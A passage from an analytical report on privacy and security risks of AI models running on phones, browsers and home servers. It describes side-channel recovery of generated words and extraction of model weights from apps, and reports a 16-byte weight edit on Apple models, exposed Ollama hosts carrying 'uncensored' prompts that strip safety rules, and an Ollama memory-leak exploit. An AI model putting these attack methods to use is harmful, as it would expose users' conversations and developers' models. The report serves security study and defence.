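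The local program is more exposed to this attack than the cloud version, because the cloud version visits websites from the provider's machines. Jeong and colleagues assume that the user has no VPN and that the site names are visible. Their defences, such as mixing in decoy searches, made the attack 29% less effective on average.

### What companies receive

A cloud provider has the content of conversations, so its mistakes can reveal much more than packet sizes can. Jeong and colleagues cite misconfigurations at OpenAI and xAI's chatbot Grok that exposed private prompts to public indexing. A conversation that never leaves the user's device can't leak this way.

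*The Web-CLI* (2026) describes a chat program that runs inside a web browser and sends nothing out after it has downloaded the model, which takes up from 1 GB to more than 8 GB. A user can check whether the program works locally by disconnecting from the internet and seeing if it still answers.

Working offline doesn't guarantee privacy, because software can save data and send it later. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) describes a maternal-health assistant that answers on a phone without a connection, then uploads the stored conversation and telemetry when the phone reconnects. The Cyber Centre also wants offline devices to store security logs and send them later. Depending on what the logs contain, improving oversight of the device this way may reduce the user's privacy.

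*Synthesizing Smart Home Privacy Protection Mechanisms Across Academic Proposals and Commercial Documentations* (2025) found that 66 of 86 smart-home products rely on the cloud for processing, according to their documentation, and that only 11 describe purely local processing. A speaker, for example, may detect its wake word locally but still send the request that follows to a server.

It is harder to tell what happens to data when an assistant mixes local and cloud processing. Magid (2025), in *AppleStorm*, intercepted the traffic of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, on a Mac with the company's newer AI features switched on. Asking the time produced no traffic. Asking about the weather sent Apple the Mac's location and a list of its weather apps, including one inside a Windows virtual machine. The traffic also contained the title of a confidential document.

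When Magid used Siri to send a WhatsApp message, the text and the recipient's phone number went to Apple's ordinary Siri servers, which are outside its Private Cloud Compute system. The message still went through when he blocked Siri's communication with Apple, so sending it didn't require the transfer. Turning off the setting that lets Siri learn from WhatsApp did not stop the transfer. By contrast, a table in Magid's conference slides lists no servers and no data sent for Image Playground, Apple's picture generator.

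According to Magid, Apple acknowledged the problem in March 2025, but in July it attributed the behaviour to the way outside apps use SiriKit, its tool for connecting them to Siri. That explanation is hard to accept because Magid saw the same thing with iMessage, Apple's own messaging service. Apple told CyberScoop that it "respectfully disagrees" with the research, and argued that its privacy policies disclose the practices (*Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence’s data handling*, 2025). Magid's employer sells tools for monitoring AI traffic, so it has an interest in the finding, but anyone with similar software can repeat the test.

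Those measurements cover one version of macOS, and Apple has since announced a new Siri. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reports that, according to Apple, requests too complex for the phone go to Private Cloud Compute. EFF, the digital rights group, examined Apple's and Google's assistants and concluded that when people use them to compose messages, the companies usually receive at least a temporary copy of the text.

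That Privacy Guy's *Google quietly removes on device AI privacy claim* reports that Chrome's settings page used to state that the browser's local AI model sent no user data to Google's servers, but now states only that the model runs on the device. Google's removal of this assurance is a reason to measure Chrome's traffic, but it doesn't show that the browser sends such data.

*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) grades the controls described in public documentation for Apple's on-device models, Private Cloud Compute, Google's Gemini Nano on Android, and Recall, a Microsoft feature that saves and indexes snapshots of the user's screen. On a scale from 0 to 3, all four reached only level 1 for limiting the data they use and for keeping data from different contexts apart. These scores reflect documented controls, so a low score doesn't mean that data leaked.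 Chung and Badhe, who work for Google, argue that running a model locally doesn't determine how long an assistant keeps data, who else can read it, or when the assistant uses the cloud.

### What stays on the disk

Data processed locally may stay on the device for a long time. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) entered ten prompts in each of three popular programs for running language models on a personal computer, on both Windows and Linux. Murtuza then shut the machine down and searched a copy of the disk.

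| Program | What he recovered from the disk |
|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten prompts and all the answers, with times and settings |
| Ollama | All prompts typed at the command line, but no answers |
| llama.cpp, prompt included in the launch command | The prompts, from the computer's command history |
| llama.cpp, interactive chat | Nothing |

These results depend mostly on whether the program saves a chat history. LM Studio keeps conversations as readable text files, so recovering them took no special skill. It may also keep text extracted from documents that the user has since deleted. An interactive llama.cpp session exists only in memory, so to recover it an investigator would have to copy the memory before the program closes.

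Murtuza assumed that the investigator had full access to the computer and that the suspect had not encrypted the disk. Encryption would protect these files from someone who steals a laptop while it is switched off, but not from malware that runs after the owner has logged in. Some owners also leave their model servers open to the internet, so strangers can access them without touching the computer.

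A local chat history is probably better than a cloud one for someone who fears a data breach at a chatbot company, but it may be worse for someone who shares a computer with an abusive partner. The partner can also read a cloud history if the browser is still logged in, though the victim can log out or delete the history from another device.

### Reading words from a chip's radio emissions

Encrypting the disk doesn't hide the computation. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded the radio emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5 while it ran a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, using a small loop probe on the underside of the board, directly beneath the processor. Some side-channel attacks recover a model's secret weights, but in this experiment the weights were public and the secret was the conversation.

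The leak comes from the last large calculation before the model produces each token:

z = Wh

The hidden state, h, is a list of 2,048 numbers that the model computes from the conversation so far. W is a table with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. To score a token, the chip multiplies each number in h by the matching number in that token's row and adds up the products. For example, if h were just (2, 1) and the row for "cancer" were (3, 1), "cancer" would score 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. If the row for "cough" were (1, 2), "cough" would score 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. The model then picks its next token, usually one with a high score.

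The table W is the same each time, so differences in the emissions during this step come largely from h. The step takes about 263 million multiplications and lasted 22.5 milliseconds in the experiment, long enough for more than 11 million measurements.

The researchers instructed the model to say "hello" followed by one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", "HIV" or "depression", and recorded each word 2,415 times. They turned each recording into a picture of its frequencies over time and trained an image-recognition network to identify the word. Networks trained on the raw signal were right only 5 to 7% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

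| Attack | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among the 50 words | New recordings of the 50 words | Correct 97.2% of the time |
| Estimate h, then score all 128,256 tokens | New recordings of the 50 words | Correct 94.3% of the time |
| Estimate h, then score all 128,256 tokens | 25 words left out of training | Correct token in the top 100 for 67% of recordings, with a median rank of 54 |
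| Estimate h, then reconstruct the user's prompt | 1,024 prompts containing the 50 words | Exact sensitive word in 88.7% of cases |

A median rank of 54 puts the correct token in the top 0.05% of the vocabulary, far better than chance. But the best version of the attack almost never ranked an unseen word in the top five, so it couldn't identify new words outright. An early version had a median rank of 1,327. Alhalawani and colleagues improved this to 443 by removing the part of h that all words share, and then to about 54 by training the network to rank the correct token against the whole vocabulary.

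The 50-word classifier often matched recordings of medical words that were not in its training data to one of its 50 words with high confidence. Its confidence was lower for random English words. This suggests that an attacker could sometimes tell that a conversation was about health without identifying the exact words.

The prompt reconstruction is less impressive than its figure suggests because the tested prompts all asked the model to repeat a word. An attacker who recovered that word from the answer already had the only sensitive part of the prompt. Nobody has shown that the method works on questions whose answers may run to several paragraphs, such as whether a rash could be a sign of HIV.

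Other conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers fixed the processor's clock at 1.5 GHz, whereas a device in normal use may change speed. During collection, a timing signal from the Pi marked where the relevant calculation began. The researchers suggest that an attacker could find that point by matching patterns in the emissions, but they didn't test this. The attacker also has to train on a reference device. The training and test recordings came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack transfers to another board or another day.

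The attack needs a manageable number of training recordings. With 250 per word, the 50-word classifier was already right 89% of the time. The need for close contact is a bigger obstacle, since someone who can put a probe under a computer can often steal it or install malware instead. The attack makes more sense against a device in a public place with an encrypted disk, such as a medical kiosk. A metal shield would weaken the signal, and the software could shuffle the order of the multiplications to make recordings harder to compare.

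A malicious program on the same device might not need a probe. Alhalawani and colleagues cite an attack that recovered up to 40% of English text by monitoring the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data.

In principle, an internet provider could use Whisper Leak on all its customers at once, while a probe reads only one device. Cloud traffic is therefore the greater concern for mass surveillance, even though the probe can reveal an exact word and Whisper Leak reveals only a topic.

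### Data used to train the model

A stored model can also reveal information about the people whose data trained it. *A Survey* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that test whether a particular record was in the training data and attacks that try to reconstruct the data. Both can work from a model's answers, so cloud models are vulnerable too, but a copy on a device allows unlimited attempts and may also expose the weights. In the tests of partly hidden models described earlier, access to weights made the first kind of attack more accurate. Developers can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence. The people exposed are usually strangers to the device's owner, such as patients whose records trained a diagnostic model. If the model also learns from its owner's messages, a thief who copies it may learn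 something about those too.

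## Surveys of the models shipped in apps, browsers and operating systems

Attackers can often read a model directly from its files, because many developers ship their models unencrypted. In two large surveys of Android apps, about a third to three quarters of the models were unencrypted, depending on the sample and how the models were counted. Apple also leaves the weights of many of its own system models readable. It is much less clear how many of these models were worth stealing.

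### How researchers look for models

An Android app comes as a compressed package that anyone can download and unpack. Researchers collect thousands of these packages, search them for model files, and test whether the files are readable. If a file is encrypted, they may run the app and look for the decrypted weights in memory.

For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) wrote programs to carry out these steps, and later researchers reused the programs. Their search program looks in an app's code for the names of machine-learning frameworks, such as "tensorflow", and for files whose name, folder and size suggest a model. It can't find a model that the app downloads after installation. The team found 109 apps that contained a framework but no model, and left them out of its count.

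The program also misses frameworks that aren't on its list. In a test on 219 apps known to use machine learning, it missed 30, or 14%. The paper reports a miss rate of 6.8%, but that is a share of all 438 apps tested, half of which had no machine learning. Some developers compile the model into program code, which leaves no model file to find. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents one of several tools that try to recover the model from such code.

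The next step is to tell an encrypted file from a readable one. Mengwei Xu and colleagues, who surveyed 16,500 apps in 2019, counted a model as encrypted if its framework couldn't load it. But a file may also fail to load because the developer used an unusual format. Sun and colleagues instead measured each file's entropy, meaning how evenly it uses the 256 possible values of a byte:

H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

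Here p(b) is the share of the file's bytes that have the value b. If all 256 values are equally common, H is 8. Encrypted data look random and score very close to 8, while most unencrypted models score between 3.5 and 7.5. The team set the threshold for encryption at 7.99, after ruling out compressed files, which also score high. Files shorter than about 18 kilobytes usually score below 7.99 even if their data are perfectly random, because some values come up more often by chance. The survey would therefore count a very small encrypted model as unprotected.

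An attacker who can read a model still has to work out what its inputs and outputs mean before using it, and this may require studying the app's code. One malware detector in the survey had an unencrypted model but an encrypted list of the more than a thousand features that the model takes as input. Sun and colleagues recovered the list by intercepting the app's decryption function.

They used a similar trick to get encrypted models out of memory. Their second program intercepts the function that an app calls when it has finished with a block of memory, and copies the block before the app discards it. This was enough for 12 of the 15 extracted models that the paper describes individually. The step only works if somebody can make the app use its model. Many of the Chinese apps were for banking or loans and wouldn't start their face recognition for a user without a local phone number or bank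 account. A failure for that reason isn't evidence of how well the developer protected the model.

### Two surveys of Android apps

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. The share was 74% on Google Play, 41% on Tencent's store and 34% on 360 Mobile Assistant, which supplied more than three quarters of the machine-learning apps.

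Part of the explanation is who made the models. Many Chinese apps bought face-recognition software from specialist vendors such as SenseTime. Of the apps using SenseTime's framework, 79% had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of those using Google's TensorFlow.

The survey's other well-known result is its report of extracting models from 66% of protected apps, but its counts give different percentages. The team picked 82 of the 866 apps with encrypted models, got the model running in 29 and extracted it from 18. That is 62% of the 29 and 22% of the 82. Neither percentage is a good estimate for protected apps in general, because the team favoured models that many apps shared and apps that were easy to operate, and spent at most two hours on each app. The extractions affect more than those 18 apps, because the same models appeared in 347 apps, about 40% of the 866. One model, which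 checks that a camera is facing a living person rather than a photograph, was in 81 apps.

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, ran the same search program on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 model files, of which only about 3,000 were distinct. Of all the files, 48.81% were unencrypted, or 33.83% counting each distinct model once.

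The paper calls these percentages "success rates", which has caused some confusion. In their review of attacks on devices, Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that the survey successfully extracted 16,500 models, but that is the number of files found, whether encrypted or not. About 8,000 of the files were readable, and these were copies of roughly 1,000 distinct models.

Nayan and colleagues also tried to reproduce the extraction of models from memory. They chose ten encrypted models at random and recovered none in full. Some apps resisted the tool or never started their model, and others required foreign phone numbers or bank accounts. The tool also could not reliably identify where a model began and ended in memory.

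| | Sun and colleagues | Nayan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the apps | Trending and new apps on Google Play, recently updated apps on two Chinese stores | AndroZoo, an archive of apps from several stores |
| Apps or packages | 46,753 | About 210,000 |
| Model files found | 6,522 | About 16,500 |
| Machine-learning apps with unencrypted models | 41% | Not given |
| Model files unencrypted | 65% | 48.81% |
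| Distinct models unencrypted | 74% in Chinese stores, 77% on Google Play | 33.83% |
| Encrypted models recovered from memory | 18 of 29 that ran | 0 of 10 tried |

(The 65% comes from the earlier paper's own counts, 4,254 of 6,522 files, although the text next to them gives 77%.)

The two surveys' samples are too different to support the large improvement in model encryption that the table seems to show. In one survey, the unencrypted share ranged from 34% to 74% of apps depending on the store, so a different mix of stores could easily produce the gap between the surveys. Within their own sample, Nayan and colleagues found that the unencrypted share rose between 2020 and 2023. They describe their overall result as consistent with the earlier survey's, but they are comparing a share of models with a share of apps.

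The zero in the last row is probably due more to an ageing tool than to strong encryption. DeMistify, a newer tool that extracts a model and reuses the app's services around it, worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%), according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues. All these results show that app developers very often leave a model where an ordinary user can copy it.

### The models inside Apple's operating systems

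App surveys leave out the models that come with the phone. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined the models that Apple builds into its operating systems to sort text messages, predict when a battery will finish charging, suggest widgets and listen for Siri's wake word. They took the models from six system images (installable copies of an operating system), an old iPhone X, and a virtual iPhone that they had jailbroken to remove Apple's restrictions on what its owner can change.

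This produced 1,137 artifacts, which are models or loose files of model data. The number of distinct models is much smaller, because Apple ships the same ones on several products. For example, 86 of the 102 artifacts from the Apple TV system were identical to others in the collection. The virtual iPhone alone held 320 model files.

Agyemang and colleagues found readable parameters in 368 of the 1,137. For weights stored in separate files, their program read a sample of the bytes as decimal numbers and checked that the numbers were a sensible size. Encrypted bytes would fail this check because some would read as extremely large numbers, but a block of zeros would pass. The team reports that 43 of the 281 weight files passed only on samples in which every number was the same, and those 43 hold just over half of the data.

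The figure could also be too low. The test didn't detect weights in some compressed formats, which are just as easy to read with the right program, and the team found no encryption in any of the file types it examined. So 368 is only the number this test could confirm, and the result doesn't show that Apple had encrypted the other 769.

The researchers then converted 155 of Apple's compiled models into a form that standard software can run, and tested these and others with more than 77,000 altered inputs. The clearest result came from a text-message filter for Indian English that separates promotions from ordinary business messages. The filter sorted all 20 test messages correctly, but changed its answer on 13 when the researchers inserted invisible characters between the letters. A version for American English changed its answer on 14, but the researchers tested it with their own method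 of turning text into numbers because they couldn't find Apple's.

A spammer could have developed this attack without reading the model's weights, by sending messages with invisible characters to their own phone and seeing how the filter sorted them. Some of the worst results, in which an attack changed every answer, came from inputs that a phone may never encounter in use, such as all zeros. Even without tampering, the filters labelled 8 or 9 out of 10 invented phishing messages as ordinary business messages, because they were built to catch advertising, and they would do the same in a data centre.

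### Sixteen bytes on a jailbroken phone

Agyemang and colleagues altered one of Apple's smallest models, which decides whether to group a user's recent interactions or show only the latest. Its weight file is 208 bytes long. They overwrote four weights of four bytes each with extreme values. The model then switched from grouping to showing the latest on seven of eight test inputs, with complete confidence, and was evenly split on the eighth. Changing 64 bytes in another model made it predict, for every test input, that the user would engage with a widget.

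In the code they inspected, the researchers found nothing that checked the weights when the system loaded them. The weights are protected by the seal on the system volume, the part of the storage that holds the operating system. Apple signs the volume's contents, the phone verifies the signature at start-up, and the volume is then read-only. On the jailbroken device, a single command made the volume writable, but restarting brought back the original model. The researchers argue that an attacker who controls the start-up process could make the change permanent.

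This shows that the edit is easy once an attacker has defeated the phone's main defences. Such an attacker could usually do worse than rearrange suggestions, such as read the owner's messages. The team called the model directly and didn't observe any part of iOS acting on the altered answer. Checking each weight file at load time would have caught the edits, but an attacker with that much control might be able to disable the check. The result would be more worrying for a model that controls something important, because a 16-byte change is hard to spot. An insider at a cloud provider could make a similar edit.

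### What Apple said, and about what

Agyemang and colleagues sent Apple three reports. One concerned a hand-gesture model that crashes any app that loads it, and the other two concerned internal labels that Apple had left in its model files and an internal storage address. Apple reproduced the crash but wrote that "it only crashes your own application process". It declined all three reports on the grounds that the findings don't cross a security boundary.

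Apple's decision seems right, and the researchers accept it. A security boundary separates parties with different permissions, such as one app from another, and an app that crashes itself has gained nothing. That would change if a stranger could send a video that crashed the system's own media-analysis program, which is supposed to use the same model. The program did not crash when the researchers tried a video containing hands, or when they separately watched it run for 13.7 hours. The storage address led nowhere when they tested it.

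However, the reply doesn't cover the findings that matter most for edge AI. The researchers never reported the missing check on weights, because exploiting it requires control of the device, and none of the three reports was about readable weights. Apple might well have declined a report of the 16-byte edit for the same reason, since an attacker who can make the edit has already crossed the boundaries that Apple defends.

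Readable weights are mostly a risk to Apple itself. Nayan and colleagues note that Core ML, Apple's machine-learning framework, lets developers encrypt their models. If Apple doesn't encrypt a model that sorts widgets, that is most likely because it sees little there to protect.

### The model that Chrome installs

The security company TrendAI reports in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that Google's Chrome browser installs a much larger model, at 4.27 GB, on qualifying desktops without asking the user. Any website with a secure (HTTPS) address can then run the model. According to TrendAI, Chrome doesn't ask visitors for consent, show them that the model is running, or limit how often a site can use it.

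Google's documentation supports the first part of this. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the company confirmed an installed size of about 4 GB. Google's help page asks for about 20 GB of free space, a requirement that *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation* (Mehrotra, 2026) also describes as added in August. By then, users had been complaining for months about a huge file, weights.bin, that Chrome had downloaded by itself. The help page also says that users can switch the feature off in Chrome's settings, which TrendAI's summary omits.

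Google also intends websites to use the local model, Gemini Nano, and invites developers to build pages that use it to translate a text, summarise it or identify its language. Vivian Voss, a blogger, supports TrendAI's point about the missing limits but found one restriction. An advert or other item embedded from a different site can use the model only if the surrounding page allows it. Voss also points out that any page can check whether the model is available. The result reveals something about the visitor's hardware, which helps advertisers recognise the same computer again.

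Installing Chrome's model puts its weights within reach of anyone who owns a qualifying computer, but TrendAI's concern is unsupervised use. A website can use the model without an account, the model runs on the visitor's computer, and no provider monitors the site's requests. The potential harm depends on the model's abilities, which are limited by its size. TrendAI sells security products, so it has some interest in raising alarm, but the basic difference from a cloud service is real and follows from where the model runs.

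### Whether the exposed models were worth stealing

None of these surveys recorded how many of the exposed models their owners wanted to keep secret. Some evidence suggests that many were publicly available. On Google Play, Sun and colleagues found 46 files in the format of Tesseract, a free text-recognition program whose standard models anyone can download. In the later survey, each distinct unencrypted model appeared about eight times on average, compared with about four times for each encrypted model. Widely copied models are more likely to be public, although some copies may come from different versions of the same app.

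Developers are also more likely to encrypt a model that they consider valuable, so the unencrypted share probably overstates the loss. But when Sun and colleagues contacted 12 large vendors, one of the five that replied didn't know that its models could leak, and another hadn't realised what a leak could lead to. Two said they knew of no practical protection.

The survey puts the potential loss in the millions of dollars, which looks high for a typical model. Its worked example totals $772,040, of which $725,000 is a year's salary for five engineers. A thief who only wants to use a model saves the price of a licence instead. Face++, a Chinese vendor of face recognition, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that works offline, and $10,000 for online authorisation of up to 10,000 devices. Those sums are large enough to tempt a small app company. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases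 in which different companies' apps contained the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. They suspect misuse but didn't establish it, and related companies could have had permission to share.

A Chinese lawsuit provides much better evidence of copying for gain. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had trained a model on artists' drawings to turn users' photos and videos into comic-style characters. A rival camera app, B612, later launched a similar effect. According to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), judges compared the two models and found their structure and the data in their layers nearly identical, and B612's operator, Yiruike, offered no evidence of substantial differences. On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a ruling that Yiruike had used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model without permission. It ruled this unfair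 competition but held that copyright law did not protect the model.

The report of the ruling doesn't explain how Yiruike got the model. Copying it from the Douyin app would have been an obvious way, but it could also have come from a former employee or a server leak. The case therefore shows that a competitor will take a model's weights to make money, but not that running the model on phones made this possible.

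Most documented attempts to copy models for gain have targeted cloud models, in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI described. This may be partly because cloud providers are better able to notice copying. They can search their logs for suspicious accounts, whereas a vendor that sells offline licences can't even count the devices running its model. Douyin had a visible clue because the copied model produced comic characters in a rival's app. A company that used a copied fraud-detection model internally would leave no such clue.

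## Measurements of unsupervised hosts and late patches

A vendor of offline models can't count the devices that run them, but outsiders can count some, because many owners leave their machines open to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security company SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, and the internet-scanning company Censys, provides the best-known count. It covers Ollama, a free program for running open-weight language models on one's own hardware. Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 hosts (machines with their own internet address) in 130 countries.

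### Models that answer strangers

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner can change one setting to reach it from another machine, but this also lets in everybody else unless a firewall blocks outside traffic. Ollama has no built-in login. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), users have asked for one since October 2023, but the maintainers turned down working code and advised owners to check passwords with a separate program in front of Ollama. Ollama also keeps no log of requests by default.

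The company that trained the model never sees these requests, and the owner probably doesn't either. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts with standard "uncensored" instructions for the model to drop its safety rules. That is about 0.1% of the total, but SentinelLABS could read the instructions only on hosts that revealed them.

About 48% of the hosts advertised models that can call tools, for example to run code or query another program. SentinelLABS considers this, combined with the missing login, the most serious risk it found. The figure probably overstates the danger, because it describes only what the model can do. In Ollama, the program that sends the prompt also supplies the tools and carries out the calls. A stranger who reaches the host can use its model to direct the stranger's own tools, but doesn't automatically gain access to the owner's files. For that, the stranger would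 need an assistant that the owner had connected to those files and also left open.

There is less evidence about what strangers do with the models they find. *How many states are there in the United States?* (Stevens, 2026) describes logs from a honeypot, a decoy machine that records whoever contacts it. Many visitors sent the question in the title, apparently to find working models they could use for free. SecurityWeek mentions a Pillar Security report on a criminal operation that hijacked more than 30 language models and made money from them. By contrast, CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a decoy that recorded no attacks on the AI itself during 72 hours in May 2026. Seven addresses using the same tools sent three quarters of the traffic, and they only listed which services were there. The attacks it did record sought passwords and cloud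 keys, as they would on any server.

These scans count only copies of Ollama that strangers can access. They miss properly configured copies, which no provider monitors either, so the number of language models running without a provider's supervision is probably much larger.

### How 20,000 hosts become 175,000

Other counts of open Ollama hosts are much lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports 21,100 on one day in September 2025. Many looked like honeypots because they seemed to run dozens of unrelated services at once. Removing these left about 10,600. Censys sent the remaining hosts two harmless questions, and about 1,500 answered at least one.

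At the other extreme, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reports about 300,000, and *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found 155,423 in FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Ollama hosts or services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Entries in FOFA's index | 155,423 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | All hosts | 21,100 |
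| Censys | The same day | Hosts left after removing likely honeypots | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Hosts open without a login | 12,269 |
| CyberDesserts | 11 May 2026 | Hosts listed by two search engines | 25,000 to 30,000 |
| Cyera | 5 May 2026 | "Internet-facing instances" | About 300,000 |

The SentinelLABS and Censys counts differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared at any point during its scan, including the 36% that appeared only once. It may also have counted some computers several times, because a home connection's internet address can change.

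The scan's totals fit this explanation. It recorded 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day, which is close to Censys' 21,100 if the scanners usually recorded each open host once a day. About 23,000 hosts appeared more than 100 times each and produced 76% of the observations. They averaged roughly 240 observations each over the 293 days, as expected from machines that are nearly always on. For someone looking for a model to misuse, these 23,000 hosts matter much more than the 63,000 that appeared once.

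The FOFA figure is harder to explain. Hou and colleagues counted services, and several services can share a machine. Across the 15 programs they studied, one web domain accounted for 6,206 entries that led to two internet addresses. But when they contacted a sample of 384 Ollama entries, 80% responded without a login, so out-of-date entries can't be the main reason for the high total. Cyera doesn't explain how it reached 300,000, which is at least ten times the number CyberDesserts got from two search engines six days later.

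### Homes and rented servers

Many of these hosts aren't edge devices. LeakIX found about a third of its 12,269 hosts at four hosting companies (Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo), which rent out servers in data centres. Amazon's share may include some of the honeypots that Censys noticed there.

SentinelLABS classified its hosts in two ways, with different results. When grouped by type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When grouped more broadly, 32% were on telecom or residential networks, 32% were with the largest cloud companies, and 16% had no label. Hosts that are always on behave more like cloud servers, while those on home networks are online intermittently. A one-day count therefore finds proportionally more rented servers than a count over many months.

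When a company runs Ollama on a rented server, the model is in a data centre, but the hosting company normally doesn't read the prompts or monitor how people use the model. Monitoring therefore depends on who operates the model. Location matters more once someone has noticed abuse, because a hosting company can shut down a rented server after a complaint, while nobody has a comparable way to shut down a computer in a stranger's home.

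The hosts are also very similar. The same three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, led every ranking in the scan, and 72% of the model formats it recorded, compressed or uncompressed, used 4-bit weights. An attack that works on one popular combination of model and format could work on thousands of hosts, and no maker can update them all.

### Fixes that are late before they reach the phone

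*Aftershock* provides the best recent measurements of patch delay on phones. It tracked security fixes from Linux, the kernel underneath Android, to Google's Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. A fix goes first into Google's common Android kernel, then into a dated branch of that kernel, and finally into the firmware the phone downloads.

The study looked at 17 flaws that an ordinary app could exploit to take full control of an Android system. Google shipped a fix during the study in eight cases, where a case is one flaw on one phone model. These fixes reached the phones a median of 181 days after the Linux fix, and none took less than 60 days. Another nine cases were still unfixed when the study ended, after a median of 154 days, so the final median may well be higher.

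Hardly any of this delay comes from phones being offline. If a maker takes 181 days to prepare a fix and phones then check in every 14 days on average, the fix reaches a phone that does update after about 195 days. Daily check-ins would shorten this by only 7%, to 182 days.

Regular updates didn't guarantee the fix either. For one flaw, a repaired branch of the kernel was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still on an older branch on 15 September, after three firmware releases. An owner who had installed every update would still have had the flaw. This may be partly because nobody had marked these fixes as urgent, since only 3 of the 17 flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins. Fixes for well-publicised flaws arrived sooner, but there were too few cases to be sure that publicity was the cause.

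These are small numbers from two phone models, and similar measurements for cars, medical devices and cameras are hard to find. Pixels may be a favourable case, because Google makes both the phone and the operating system. Cloud servers commonly run Linux too, but its standard versions usually receive fixes much sooner than Android does.

Software outside the edge can also be slow to receive patches. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025), a study of Java packages that depend on other packages, found that maintainers took a median of 151 days to adopt an available fix. Many servers run Java, so hosting software in a data centre doesn't make patching quick unless somebody there takes responsibility for it.

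### A leak in Ollama

One flaw in Ollama shows how a fix can exist for months without most owners knowing they need it. To use the flaw, an attacker sends Ollama a model file labelled as containing far more data than it does. When Ollama converts the file to a compressed format, it reads past the end of the data and copies whatever comes next in the computer's memory into the new model. The attacker then tells Ollama to upload that model to a server of their choice. On an open host, this takes three requests and no password.

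The stolen memory can include other users' conversations, system prompts and the keys to other services. According to The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026), engineers often connect Ollama to coding tools, whose output passes through the same memory. Running the model locally keeps this data away from a cloud provider, but anyone who can connect to an open host with this flaw can steal it.

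According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, a researcher at Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026, and Ollama shared a fix on 25 February. The next day the researcher warned that releasing the fix without calling it a security update would leave owners exposed. The researcher also asked MITRE, which runs the public catalogue of software flaws, for an entry, but got no reply. Another body assigned a number on 28 April and published the entry on 1 May, 65 days after the fix. Until then, security teams that rely on the catalogue to decide what to patch had no entry to act on. Anyone who studied the changes to Ollama's public code during that time could have worked out what was wrong.

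Nobody seems to have measured how quickly owners installed the fix, but older scans suggest that many are slow to update. Malware Patrol's *Over 14000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet* checked 4,400 hosts and found that about 38% ran one of four versions from the 0.5 series, although version 0.9.0 was already out. Only about 7% ran the latest release, but that figure alone means little because Ollama releases new versions often.

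LeakIX gives a better idea of how many owners never update. In February 2026, roughly 1,000 of its 12,269 hosts, or 8%, were still vulnerable to a 2024 flaw that lets an attacker take over the machine. That is close to the 5% assumed for the hypothetical camera fleet. It isn't a true patching curve, though, because hosts constantly join and leave, and people who expose a server to the internet are probably less careful than most.

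Cyera's advisory also makes the flaw sound more widespread than it was. It describes Ollama as accepting connections from any network by default, but OSV's *CVE-2026-7482*, an entry in a public database of flaws, gives the default as local connections only, as does SentinelLABS. Most people who run Ollama on a laptop were probably never exposed to this attack from the internet.

Unlike the Mac version, Ollama for Windows installed updates without checking their signatures. It also let the update server choose where on the disk to save the file. An attacker who could control the replies to Ollama's update requests could therefore make the computer run a program of their choice at every login. The security firm Striga reported these flaws in January 2026 and published them after 90 days without a fix. The Hacker News relays advice to turn off automatic updates until a fix is available.

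Version 0.17.1 fixed the memory leak, but Windows users who installed it still had the updater flaws, which Striga found in every version from 0.12.10 to 0.22.0. Those who followed the advice would have had to install later security fixes by hand, and owners who never do that would have stopped getting them.

More fixes of this kind are on the way. Underhill (2026) reports in *DEF CON 34* that researchers presented ten flaws in llama.cpp at the security conference of that name in August 2026. Ollama uses llama.cpp as its engine, so Ollama's developers have to add each llama.cpp fix before their users can install it, much as Android's developers have to add Linux fixes.

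### Repairing how a model behaves

The memory leak had a definite cause, so Ollama's developers could add a check that compares a file's stated size with the data it contains, then test that the attack no longer works. Bad behavior in a model usually can't be fixed by correcting a single line, but the developer can retrain the model, change its standing instructions, filter its answers or go back to an older version.

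Updating Ollama doesn't fix the model either. The program and the weights are separate files, so an owner can install every security update and keep using a model in which the developer has since found a serious fault.

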